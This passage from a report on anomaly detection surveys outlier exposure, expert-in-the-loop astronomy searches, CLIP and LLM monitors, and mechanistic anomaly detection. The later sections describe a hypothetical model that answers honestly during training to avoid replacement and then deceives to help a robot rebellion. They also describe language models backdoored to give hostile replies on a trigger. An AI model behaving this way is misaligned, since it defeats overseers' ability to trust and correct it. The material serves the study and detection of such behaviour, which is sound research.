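Outlier exposure also works without class labels. Density models of CIFAR-10 tend to rate house numbers as more normal than the photographs they were trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues continued training one such model, a PixelCNN++, with a penalty whenever a stand-in's log-likelihood was not far enough below a normal photograph's. This corrected the reversal, raising the AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%, but the detector was still poor. It would have to flag 87% of the normal photographs to catch 95% of the house numbers.

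The stand-ins serve the same purpose as the artificial readings in the waste-water factory, which were a sample from the reference measure. Using real photographs instead of uniform noise means assuming that anomalies fall in the small part of image space that photographs occupy.

The usefulness of stand-in anomalies depends on their type and variety. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the network memorised the noise and got no better at finding anything else. Images from a generative network trained to produce difficult examples raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and adding real photographs brought it to 97.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, increasing the number of outlier classes from CIFAR-100 from ten to thirty raised average precision from 78.5% to 85.1%, but using fifty raised it only to 85.3%.

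Training against Wikipedia sentences worked better after the researchers made them more like the normal text. If the two differ in something as trivial as capital letters, a network can satisfy the training objective by looking for capitals, which is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. But when the researchers gave more weight to difficult outliers, the detector improved on the hardest anomalies and became slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

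### Sixty-four random pictures

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) found that a detector needs very few sample outliers, even though it might meet many kinds of anomaly, at least on benchmarks where one kind of object is normal. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal class from random photographs that contained none of the test anomalies. With 64 of these photographs, it beat the earlier methods on a test built from 30 ImageNet classes. With 128, it was competitive with the best unsupervised methods on CIFAR-10.

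Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, put the figure for ImageNet at about 256. By then the best earlier result had risen from 85.7% to 91.6%, achieved by Tack and colleagues' contrastive method. Liznerski and colleagues also tested the classifier on other data, using all the outliers.

| Normal data | Best result without outliers | Classifier with outliers |
|---|---|---|
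| CIFAR-10, one class | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, one of 30 classes | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| Birds, one of 200 species | 59.0% | 84.1% |
| Textures, one of 47 kinds | 56.8% | 73.3% |
| Handwritten digits, one digit | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| MVTec AD factory products | about 99% | 66% |

For birds and textures, the only competitor trained without outliers was the deep one-class classifier, which generally does badly on photographs, so those gains look larger than they are. On factory products, the random photographs barely helped, and adding more made little difference, because a picture of a truck doesn't show which marks on a screw are scratches.

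Ruff and colleagues suggest that a few photographs help so much because each contains informative features at many scales, from fine texture to whole shapes. They tested this by blurring the 64 outliers while leaving the normal images sharp, and the AUROC dropped quickly with even a little blur. The result fits their explanation, but the network could also have learned to separate the outliers from the normal images by sharpness, which would not help it detect the test anomalies because they are as sharp as the normal images.

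Another of their experiments suggests that the benchmark is part of the explanation. A classifier trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting everything that isn't an automobile, although the test contained no beavers. Training on beavers teaches the network to treat a different kind of object as an anomaly, and every anomaly on this benchmark is a different kind of object. Liznerski and colleagues report that both papers' methods needed many more outliers when the normal data included every class but one.

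They also tested the extreme case of training with a single outlier, using a search procedure to find the best and worst picture for each of ten ImageNet classes. With the best picture, a detector reached 79.3%, but this overstates what a user could achieve because the search judged each picture by its result on the test anomalies. The ordinary classifier reached 75.5% with the best picture and 26.3% with the worst, a difference of nearly 50 points from the choice of one photograph. Pictures with colours similar to the normal class were more common among the worst, perhaps because one such picture teaches the network to rely on whatever small difference remains.

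### When known anomalies hide others

Users who have a few real anomalies can train on those instead of random pictures, but Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) found in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* that this can make a detector worse. They compared two detectors trained only on normal data with four related ones that were also trained on labelled anomalies, using images of clothing, satellite measurements of land and records of misused radio frequencies. The labelled anomalies significantly improved detection of some kinds of anomaly and significantly harmed detection of others. The harm occurs when the labelled anomalies don't match the ones the detector is later used to find.

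To measure the effect, they fix the false-alarm rate and subtract one detector's detection rate from the other's. They call the difference the relative scoring bias. If $q$ is the share of normal inputs that each detector accepts, and both detectors' scores follow Gaussians, it equals

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 + \sigma_0\Phi^{-1}(q) - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0' + \sigma_0'\Phi^{-1}(q) - \mu_a'}{\sigma_a'}\right).$$

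$\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of normal inputs, $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the same for anomalies, and primes mark the second detector. Each term is the share of anomalies that a detector misses. A positive result means the second detector finds more anomalies.

For example, suppose the width and thickness of good washers vary independently, each following a standard Gaussian in suitable units. The factory has plenty of samples that are 3 units too wide, and wants a 5% false alarm rate. A detector trained only on good washers flags washers far from the centre in any direction. A classifier trained on good and too-wide washers learns the ratio of their densities, which depends only on the width, so it flags any washer with a width above 1.645, whatever its thickness.

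| Fault | Good washers only | Trained on too-wide washers | Both rules, half the alarms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units too wide | 77% | 91% | 86% |
| 3 units too thick | 77% | 5% | 68% |
| 3 units too narrow | 77% | 0% | 68% |

Training on the samples gains 14 points on the known fault and loses 72 and 77 on the other two. If the factory tested its new detector only on wide washers, it would see only the gain. The last column shows a simple safeguard, which flags a washer when either rule fires, with each threshold set for 2.5% false alarms.

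Some training methods try to build in such protection. Ruff and colleagues' hypersphere classifier gives a normal input the loss $\|\phi(x)\|^2$ and an outlier the loss $-\log\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's output. Training pulls normal inputs towards a single point and pushes outliers away from it in any direction. Liznerski and colleagues found that the hypersphere classifier beat the ordinary classifier when outliers were scarce (up to about 32 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10), and also on the factory products (70% against 66%). The protection isn't complete. The hypersphere classifier was one of the four detectors in which Ye and colleagues studied the effect of labelled anomalies.

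The beaver and washer examples are consistent with each other. Beavers and frogs differ from cars in the same broad way, so learning to notice one helps with the other, whereas a wide washer and a thick one have nothing in common except that the factory rejects both. Reiss and colleagues likewise expect outlier exposure to work only to the extent that the stand-ins resemble the real anomalies.

### Astronomers and their verdicts

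In a search for new phenomena, nobody has sample anomalies to train on, but an expert may recognise something interesting when it turns up. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) describes an astronomy project built on this idea. Its main data come from the Zwicky Transient Facility, which photographs the sky repeatedly. Each object has a light curve, a record of its brightness over time.

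They use "outlier" for whatever an algorithm scores as unusual and "anomaly" for something of scientific interest, although most researchers treat the two words as synonyms. In one of the project's earlier studies, 68% of the outliers were bogus light curves caused by faulty images or processing. Anomalies include phenomena that no theory predicts, phenomena that theory predicts but nobody has reliably observed, and known but rare objects.

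Pruzhinskaya and colleagues say the definition of an anomaly depends on both the expert and the task. A specialist in supernovae (exploding stars) may overlook a strange feature in the light curve of a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star, that a Cepheid expert would spot at once. Flares on small red stars are well known, but a project that collects them can reasonably treat them as anomalies in its data.

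The search then runs as a loop:

1. An algorithm ranks all objects from most to least unusual.
2. An expert examines an object at the top, with its images and its entries in other catalogues, and decides whether it is interesting.
3. The algorithm adjusts its scoring so that objects resembling the accepted ones rise and those resembling the rejected ones fall.
4. The expert looks at the new top of the list.

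For example, suppose the score adds up two measurements, one of sudden jumps in brightness and one of a smooth rise and fall. The expert rejects the first object, and the program then halves the weight on jumps.

| Object | Jumps | Rise and fall | First score | Score after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty image A | 6 | 1 | 7 | Already judged |
| Faulty image B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Supernova | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

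Without the verdict, the expert would have examined a second faulty image before the supernova. Real algorithms adjust many more than two weights, but the expert contributes the same kind of information, which the light curves alone don't contain.

In the first full test, the team searched about 26.5 million light curves and inspected 2,100 outliers. Of these, 104 looked like supernovae, and 57 of them had not been reported before. A later search for superluminous supernovae, which are far brighter than ordinary ones, started from eight known examples and about 14 million objects. The team examined 120 candidates and found eight likely superluminous supernovae, two of them new. Roughly one in twenty inspected objects was a likely find in the first search, and one in fifteen in the second. That seems good for events this rare, but Pruzhinskaya and colleagues give no count for the same data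 without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the experts' verdicts.

The project also used the loop to find faulty images, because they kept crowding the top of the lists. The team used the same telescope and algorithm as in the search for superluminous supernovae but labelled the faults as anomalies, so an object marked "no" in one search would have been marked "yes" in the other. This produced a collection of 1,127 images of artefacts for training other software.

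Expert feedback can hide truly new kinds of anomaly, because the expert judges only the top-ranked objects and every rejection lowers the rank of similar ones. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues cite gamma-ray bursts as an example of an unforeseen discovery. American satellites found them in the late 1960s while looking for secret nuclear tests. If an analyst interested only in bombs had answered "no" to each burst, a system like this one would have learned to stop showing them. Finding such anomalies requires an expert who will say "yes" to objects outside the search, but each such "yes" makes the ranking less focused on its original target.

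### Naming the normal class

Giving verdicts takes time, and it's much quicker to write down what one wants. Some methods from earlier sections already take words or rules, such as Yun and colleagues' instruction to attend to glasses and Ascárate and colleagues' logical rules. Liznerski and colleagues went further and used no training photographs at all. They took CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, and compared each new image with two phrases. If ships were normal, the phrases were "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". With $a$ and $b$ as the image's similarity to the first and second phrase, the anomaly score was

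$$s(x) = \frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}.$$

Because of the factor of 100, small differences in similarity change the score a lot. An image with similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 scores 0.12, and one with 0.22 and 0.24 scores 0.88.

The mean AUROC was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on the 200 bird species, both higher than the scores of any method in the table above that had trained on thousands of photographs. It was 90.2% on textures but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. Training CLIP further with normal images and outliers raised the figure for digits to 96.0%.

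Detecting anomalies with CLIP and a text prompt, without any normal data, is the clearest case in this report of a definition that comes entirely from outside the normal data. It works so well partly because the benchmark defines anomalies by class name, and the researchers put the class name in the prompt. The prompt "a photo of a cat" is enough to make a dog an anomaly, but whether a cat photographed through a scratched lens or from below counts as one depends on what CLIP learned from its training captions.

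### A driving monitor that asks what is odd

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) use a written definition that states a purpose instead of a class. They started from incidents with Tesla cars. In one, a car reacted to switched-off traffic lights carried on the back of a truck. In others, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Each object in such a scene is ordinary, and the car's vision system may identify it correctly, but the combination is odd. Elhafsi and colleagues use "semantic anomaly" only for such combinations, a narrower definition than any in the first section.

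Their monitor checked an image from a simulated car's camera twice a second. An object detector turned each image into a list of short descriptions, such as a car on the road. A language model, text-davinci-003, received the list with instructions to look for anything that could make the car act unsafely, unpredictably or illegally. For each object, it had to answer whether the object is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The instructions included worked answers, one of which classed a pedestrian with a bright green balloon as an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

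The first question is about something like the density that a density-based detector estimates, but the answer comes from what people have written about roads, not from counts of scenes in the car's own records. The monitor needed no normal driving data, while the two detectors Elhafsi and colleagues compared it with did. One of these, SCOD, estimates the vision network's uncertainty, and the other measures how far an image's features are from those of normal drives.

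| Monitor | Anomalies detected | Ordinary observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with correct descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Distance from normal drives | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The detection rates are generous. There were only 50 anomalies, and one alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection, so a monitor that raises many alarms can detect some anomalies by luck. But luck can't explain the language model's lead, because the distance-based detector flagged ordinary observations about as often and found only half as many anomalies. The false alarms are a more serious problem. At two observations a second, a rate of 22% means a false alarm every two or three seconds. Many came from mistakes in the descriptions, such as a real stop sign that the object detector reported as a picture on a billboard. With correct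 descriptions the rate fell to 8%, though it was still 15% at ordinary traffic lights.

The model's output also depended heavily on wording. It raised an alarm at "a house on the sidewalk" because it interpreted the house as blocking the way. In two cases, changing the order of the descriptions reversed the verdict. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that its explanations often closely copied the worked answers. Without examples, its answers were more inventive but less relevant and less reliable. They suggested giving images directly to models that accept them. Text-davinci-003 is long out of date, so its sensitivity to the order of descriptions is weak evidence about current models.

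### What the model adds to the definition

Some evidence here supports the view that language can cover anomalies nobody foresaw. The simulated roads also had an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train in the next lane, and the monitor caught all fifteen of these cases, although its instructions mentioned none of these objects. A list of forbidden objects would have had to name each one. However, the object detector could report only objects in its vocabulary, which the researchers had compiled by hand. It could not have passed any other object to the language model under its right name, so the researchers still needed some foresight when they compiled the vocabulary.

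When the instructions don't cover a case, the model relies on its general knowledge. A second experiment tested how well this works for a particular system, a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls with an extra object on the table. Some extra objects resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. The model had to say whether the extra object might confuse the robot. It flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects. The corresponding figures were 100% and 0% for human judgement, and 51% and 24% for an autoencoder.

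The model's alarms matched what people find confusing but did not help predict the robot's own failures. With a lookalike on the table, the arm failed in 136 of 250 attempts. The model had raised an alarm in 83% of those failures and in 90% of the successes. Even with nothing extra on the table, the robot failed in about 30% of attempts. Elhafsi and colleagues propose giving the model more information about the system it monitors. Somebody would have to know the robot's weaknesses to write them down, and many of its failures had no clear cause.

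A language model can also fill a gap in a way the user would reject. Suppose a university has closed a footpath to bicycles and wants a camera to watch it. A cyclist on the path would be an anomaly, but the same cyclist on a nearby street would be normal traffic. The table shows how a monitor might treat three events on the path under three instructions.

| Instruction | A cyclist | A person in a wheelchair | A person who has collapsed |
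|---|---|---|---|
| "Flag bicycles" | Alarm | No alarm | Missed |
| "Flag everything except people walking" | Alarm | False alarm | Alarm |
| "Flag anything dangerous" | Depends on the model | Probably no alarm | Depends on the model |

The first instruction covers only what the university foresaw. The second covers much more, including something the university would never want flagged. Under the third, whether the cyclist is flagged depends on what the model has learned to treat as dangerous, possibly from places with other rules. In Elhafsi and colleagues' worked answers, a cyclist on the pavement is normal because the answers are written for a car and the cyclist isn't in its way.

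The university could add a sentence about bicycles, but it would first have to notice that the monitor was not flagging them. The monitor raises no alarm both when the path has no cyclists and when the model classifies cyclists as harmless, so someone would have to watch some of the video that triggered no alarm.

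## Unusual reasons behind a language model's answers

A language model can reach an ordinary-looking answer to an ordinary-looking question in an unusual way. Asked whether a film review is positive, a model might rely on the review or on an opinion that the user mentioned earlier, and often the answer would be the same. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies one-class learning to the computation that produces the answer. Its normal data are usually a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. The detector learns how these look on trusted inputs, where there is reason to believe that the model works properly, and flags outputs that the model produced differently.

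Paul Christiano proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), an essay on his work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out when people can't check the answer.

### A diamond on camera

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault filmed by cameras, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner has many examples in which the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts pictures of the diamond, but this time because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same as the normal ones, so a detector that uses only the pictures cannot find anything wrong. But the model's computation should differ,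 since the model has to account for the tampering to predict the pictures correctly.

In the general version, $f(x)$ is a number that describes some property of the output, such as how safe the diamond appears. It varies around an average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the trusted inputs, and there are reasons why it varies. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

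those same reasons account for. An anomaly is an output that they leave unexplained, however ordinary the input looks. An odd input, on the other hand, can be perfectly normal in this sense. If a classifier recognises the rare LaPerm from the first section by its whiskers and snout, as it does other cats, there is no anomaly.

### Measuring distance between activations

The simplest detector records the model's activations on trusted inputs and flags new activations that lie far from them. This is density scoring again, so the result depends on the representation, which here comes from the model under inspection. Activations can shift because the question is harder, the topic is new, or the reason behind the answer has changed, and the detector should flag only the last of these.

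EleutherAI, a research group that ran many of the experiments below, saw two of these movements in a middle layer of a model that answered questions about city populations. The activations there varied most along a direction that separated normal from anomalous answers, and second most along one that separated easy questions from hard ones.

Suppose the activations are just these two numbers, which follow independent standard Gaussians on easy, trusted questions. Answering in an unusual way shifts the first number by 3, and a hard question shifts the second by 4. The detector flags points far from the centre and raises false alarms on 5% of trusted questions.

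| Question | Way of answering | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Usual | 5% |
| Easy | Unusual | 77% |
| Hard | Usual | 96% |
| Hard | Unusual | Over 99% |

The detector flags hard questions answered in the usual way more often than easy questions answered in an unusual way. It is also worse at telling unusual answers from usual ones when the questions are hard. Its AUROC for this is about 95% among easy questions and 76% among hard ones.

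### What an explanation would add

Christiano wants to replace the distance with an explanation of how the model's weights produce the behaviour. For the vault, the explanation might be that the pictures stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. We can check this step on a new input. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement was not stable and the explanation fails, even though the pictures haven't changed. A density over activations contains no such steps. It only records where activations usually lie, so it can flag an unusual activation that had no effect on the answer.

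An explanation may combine many reasons, and the owner may not know which are bad. In the simplest case, the reasons are separate and occur with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. Christiano proposes choosing a small number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad reason. A set $S$ of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

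The detector raises an alarm when at least one plausibly good set fails to explain the new output. The table shows the results for invented shares, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1%.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases | If it is the reason on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | Passes |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.99% | Passes |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | Alarm |
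| A new kind of defence stops the thief | 0% | Alarm |

A set of reasons can cover 99.99% of the trusted cases without including the last two, so both raise an alarm. Christiano acknowledges that a creative new way of protecting the diamond would look as suspicious as tampering. Even a perfect explanation of the normal cases would not determine which new reasons are acceptable.

He suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the plate and the cameras agree because the diamond is there, as in the trusted cases, whereas after tampering they agree because somebody interfered with both. A detector could therefore check why the two sensors agree, and might then accept the new defence. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. The idea also needs the owner to specify that a plate and a camera are two ways of measuring what matters.

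Anomalies in a model's motives are harder still to define. Christiano describes a model that always selects whatever outputs it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. During training it gives accurate answers, because inaccurate ones would get it replaced. Later it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. He hopes a detector could separate the two, since the answers vary with the model's beliefs in the first period and with its strategy in the second. But the explanation "the model gives whichever answer leads to the most paperclips" covers both periods. Whether the reason has changed therefore depends on how far back the explanation goes, and the trusted answers fit both the shorter explanation and the longer one.

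### Why nobody can compute one yet

In 2022 Christiano wrote that "we don't yet have an adequate notion" of explanation, and that finding an explanation for a given model might turn out to be impossible. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as verifying a network's behaviour with a mathematical explanation instead of one in ordinary language. A full proof would be unrealistic for a complicated model, so the explanation has to be weaker than a proof but still reliable enough to test.

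According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a first success, for a simple type of network with random weights. The method estimates the average output from the weights alone, without running the network, and is more accurate than sampling for wide networks. It doesn't yet handle trained networks. The language models in the next experiments have seven or eight billion trained weights, so the detectors had to use activations or other substitutes for an explanation.

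### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need a model that answers in two different ways and a record of which way it used. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two openly available models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that mention a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the character was Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it was Bob. In one arithmetic task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

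In an earlier version of the test, all the trusted examples mentioned Alice and all the anomalies mentioned Bob. A detector could do well just by noticing an unfamiliar name, which would be a Clever Hans effect like those in factory inspection. Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen names that behave like Alice and sixteen that behave like Bob. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test inputs were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. Every test input differed from the normal data in both name and difficulty, but only the Bob-like ones counted as anomalies. Detection got worse on most tasks and improved only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

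They tried several kinds of features:

- the activations themselves;
- attributions, which estimate how the final answer would change if one replaced a part's output with, say, its average;
- the estimated effect of such replacements on a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer;
- activations rewritten by a sparse autoencoder or a normalizing flow;
- a classifier trained to tell misconceptions from true statements;
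- the change in the model's answer when the researchers rephrased the question.

For most features, the score was either the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table gives the AUROC of the local outlier factor for two kinds of feature, combined over the model's layers. A blank means Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect.

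| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Multiplication | 99.3% | 90.0% | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| Population of a city | 98.7% | 90.9% | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Hemisphere of a city | 84.6% | 85.3% | | |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 51.3% | 95.7% | | |
| Whether a text is positive | 65.8% | 43.2% | 48.8% | 65.9% |
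| Science questions | 61.9% | 64.2% | | |

Detectors did very well on arithmetic but unevenly on everything else. On Mistral, attributions nearly solved the sentence task, where activations were close to guessing, but attributions were worse than guessing on positive and negative texts. On city populations, the same detector found almost every anomaly in one model and few in the other. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the trusted questions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks, and that the methods might be useful where mistakes do little harm but need considerable improvement for high-stakes use.

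The other features didn't change this result. Averaged over tasks, the best detectors that judge one input at a time reached about 85% on Mistral and 76% on Llama. On Mistral, the classifier trained on misconceptions reached 64% and rephrasing the question reached 51%. The density computed directly by the normalizing flow reached only 58% on Llama. Many detectors also drew nearly the same distinctions. The two scores' results on activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so agreement between them is little extra evidence that an input is anomalous. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier account of the Mistral work, also reports that its mechanistic methods did not consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

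Some of the failures have partial explanations. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so the normal data contained almost no examples of a correct "false". But the population questions had a similar reversal, and the detectors still worked on Mistral. Detection is usually easier when a model behaves very differently for the two kinds of name, though the task of judging texts was an exception.

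Detectors did better when they could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions, much as Scott and Blanchard used unchecked readings. The best one finds directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. The two-number example shows why this can help. Every test question is hard, so difficulty shifts the whole batch without spreading it out, while the mixture of usual and unusual answers spreads out the first number. A score that uses only that number has an AUROC of about 97% on hard questions, against 76% for the plain distance. As with the factory's readings, this depends on having plenty of anomalies in the batch.

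Even a high AUROC doesn't show how many properly answered hard questions would exceed a threshold set on easy ones, because it compares normal and anomalous cases under the same conditions, as in the lighting tests. A Bob-like answer also counts as an anomaly even if it is right. For example, both characters say no when asked whether 12 + 14 is 50. With the batch method on Mistral, the AUROC was 92.6% on questions where the two agree and 96.4% where they disagree. Christiano's definition requires an alarm in both cases, since the reason for the answer differs. But the detector could produce the same result by picking up some trace of which group the name belongs to, without detecting how the model reached its answer.

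### Nudging the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) flag a model's output when trusted inputs cannot account for it, rather than comparing activations. They make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and measure each copy's loss, which is how unlikely the model's original answer has become. If two inputs depend on the same mechanisms in the model, an alteration that damages one answer should damage the other. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs.

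Here are invented losses for four copies.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted question | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Harder question, same method | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Question answered by another method | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The harder question has much higher losses, but they rise and fall with the trusted ones, and correlation ignores overall size. In principle, then, this method could treat a question that is merely harder as normal, while a distance between activations would flag it.

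Keenan and colleagues didn't test that case. They report an AUROC of 100% on Alice and Bob's arithmetic with only Alice's questions as the trusted set, but the test questions were as difficult as the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' detectors were also already close to perfect on arithmetic. Keenan and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from language models trained to give a fixed hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger, where the AUROC was between 98.2% and 100% in every version. In one version, the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, which the model had to recognise from context, and four detectors based on activations scored between 45% and 76%. Detectors like Keenan and colleagues' are slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a small language model, compared with a tenth of a second for the others.

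In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a hidden trigger, the method also grouped photographs with the trigger, photographs altered to fool the classifier, and images of house numbers separately from normal photographs. The first two are signs of interference, but house numbers are only a new subject, and whoever runs the classifier has to decide whether they should raise an alarm.

Keenan and colleagues require a trusted set in which the user trusts how the model works as well as its outputs, and they note that such a set may be hard to obtain. Checking the answers isn't enough, because a correct "false" looks the same whether it comes from Alice or Bob.
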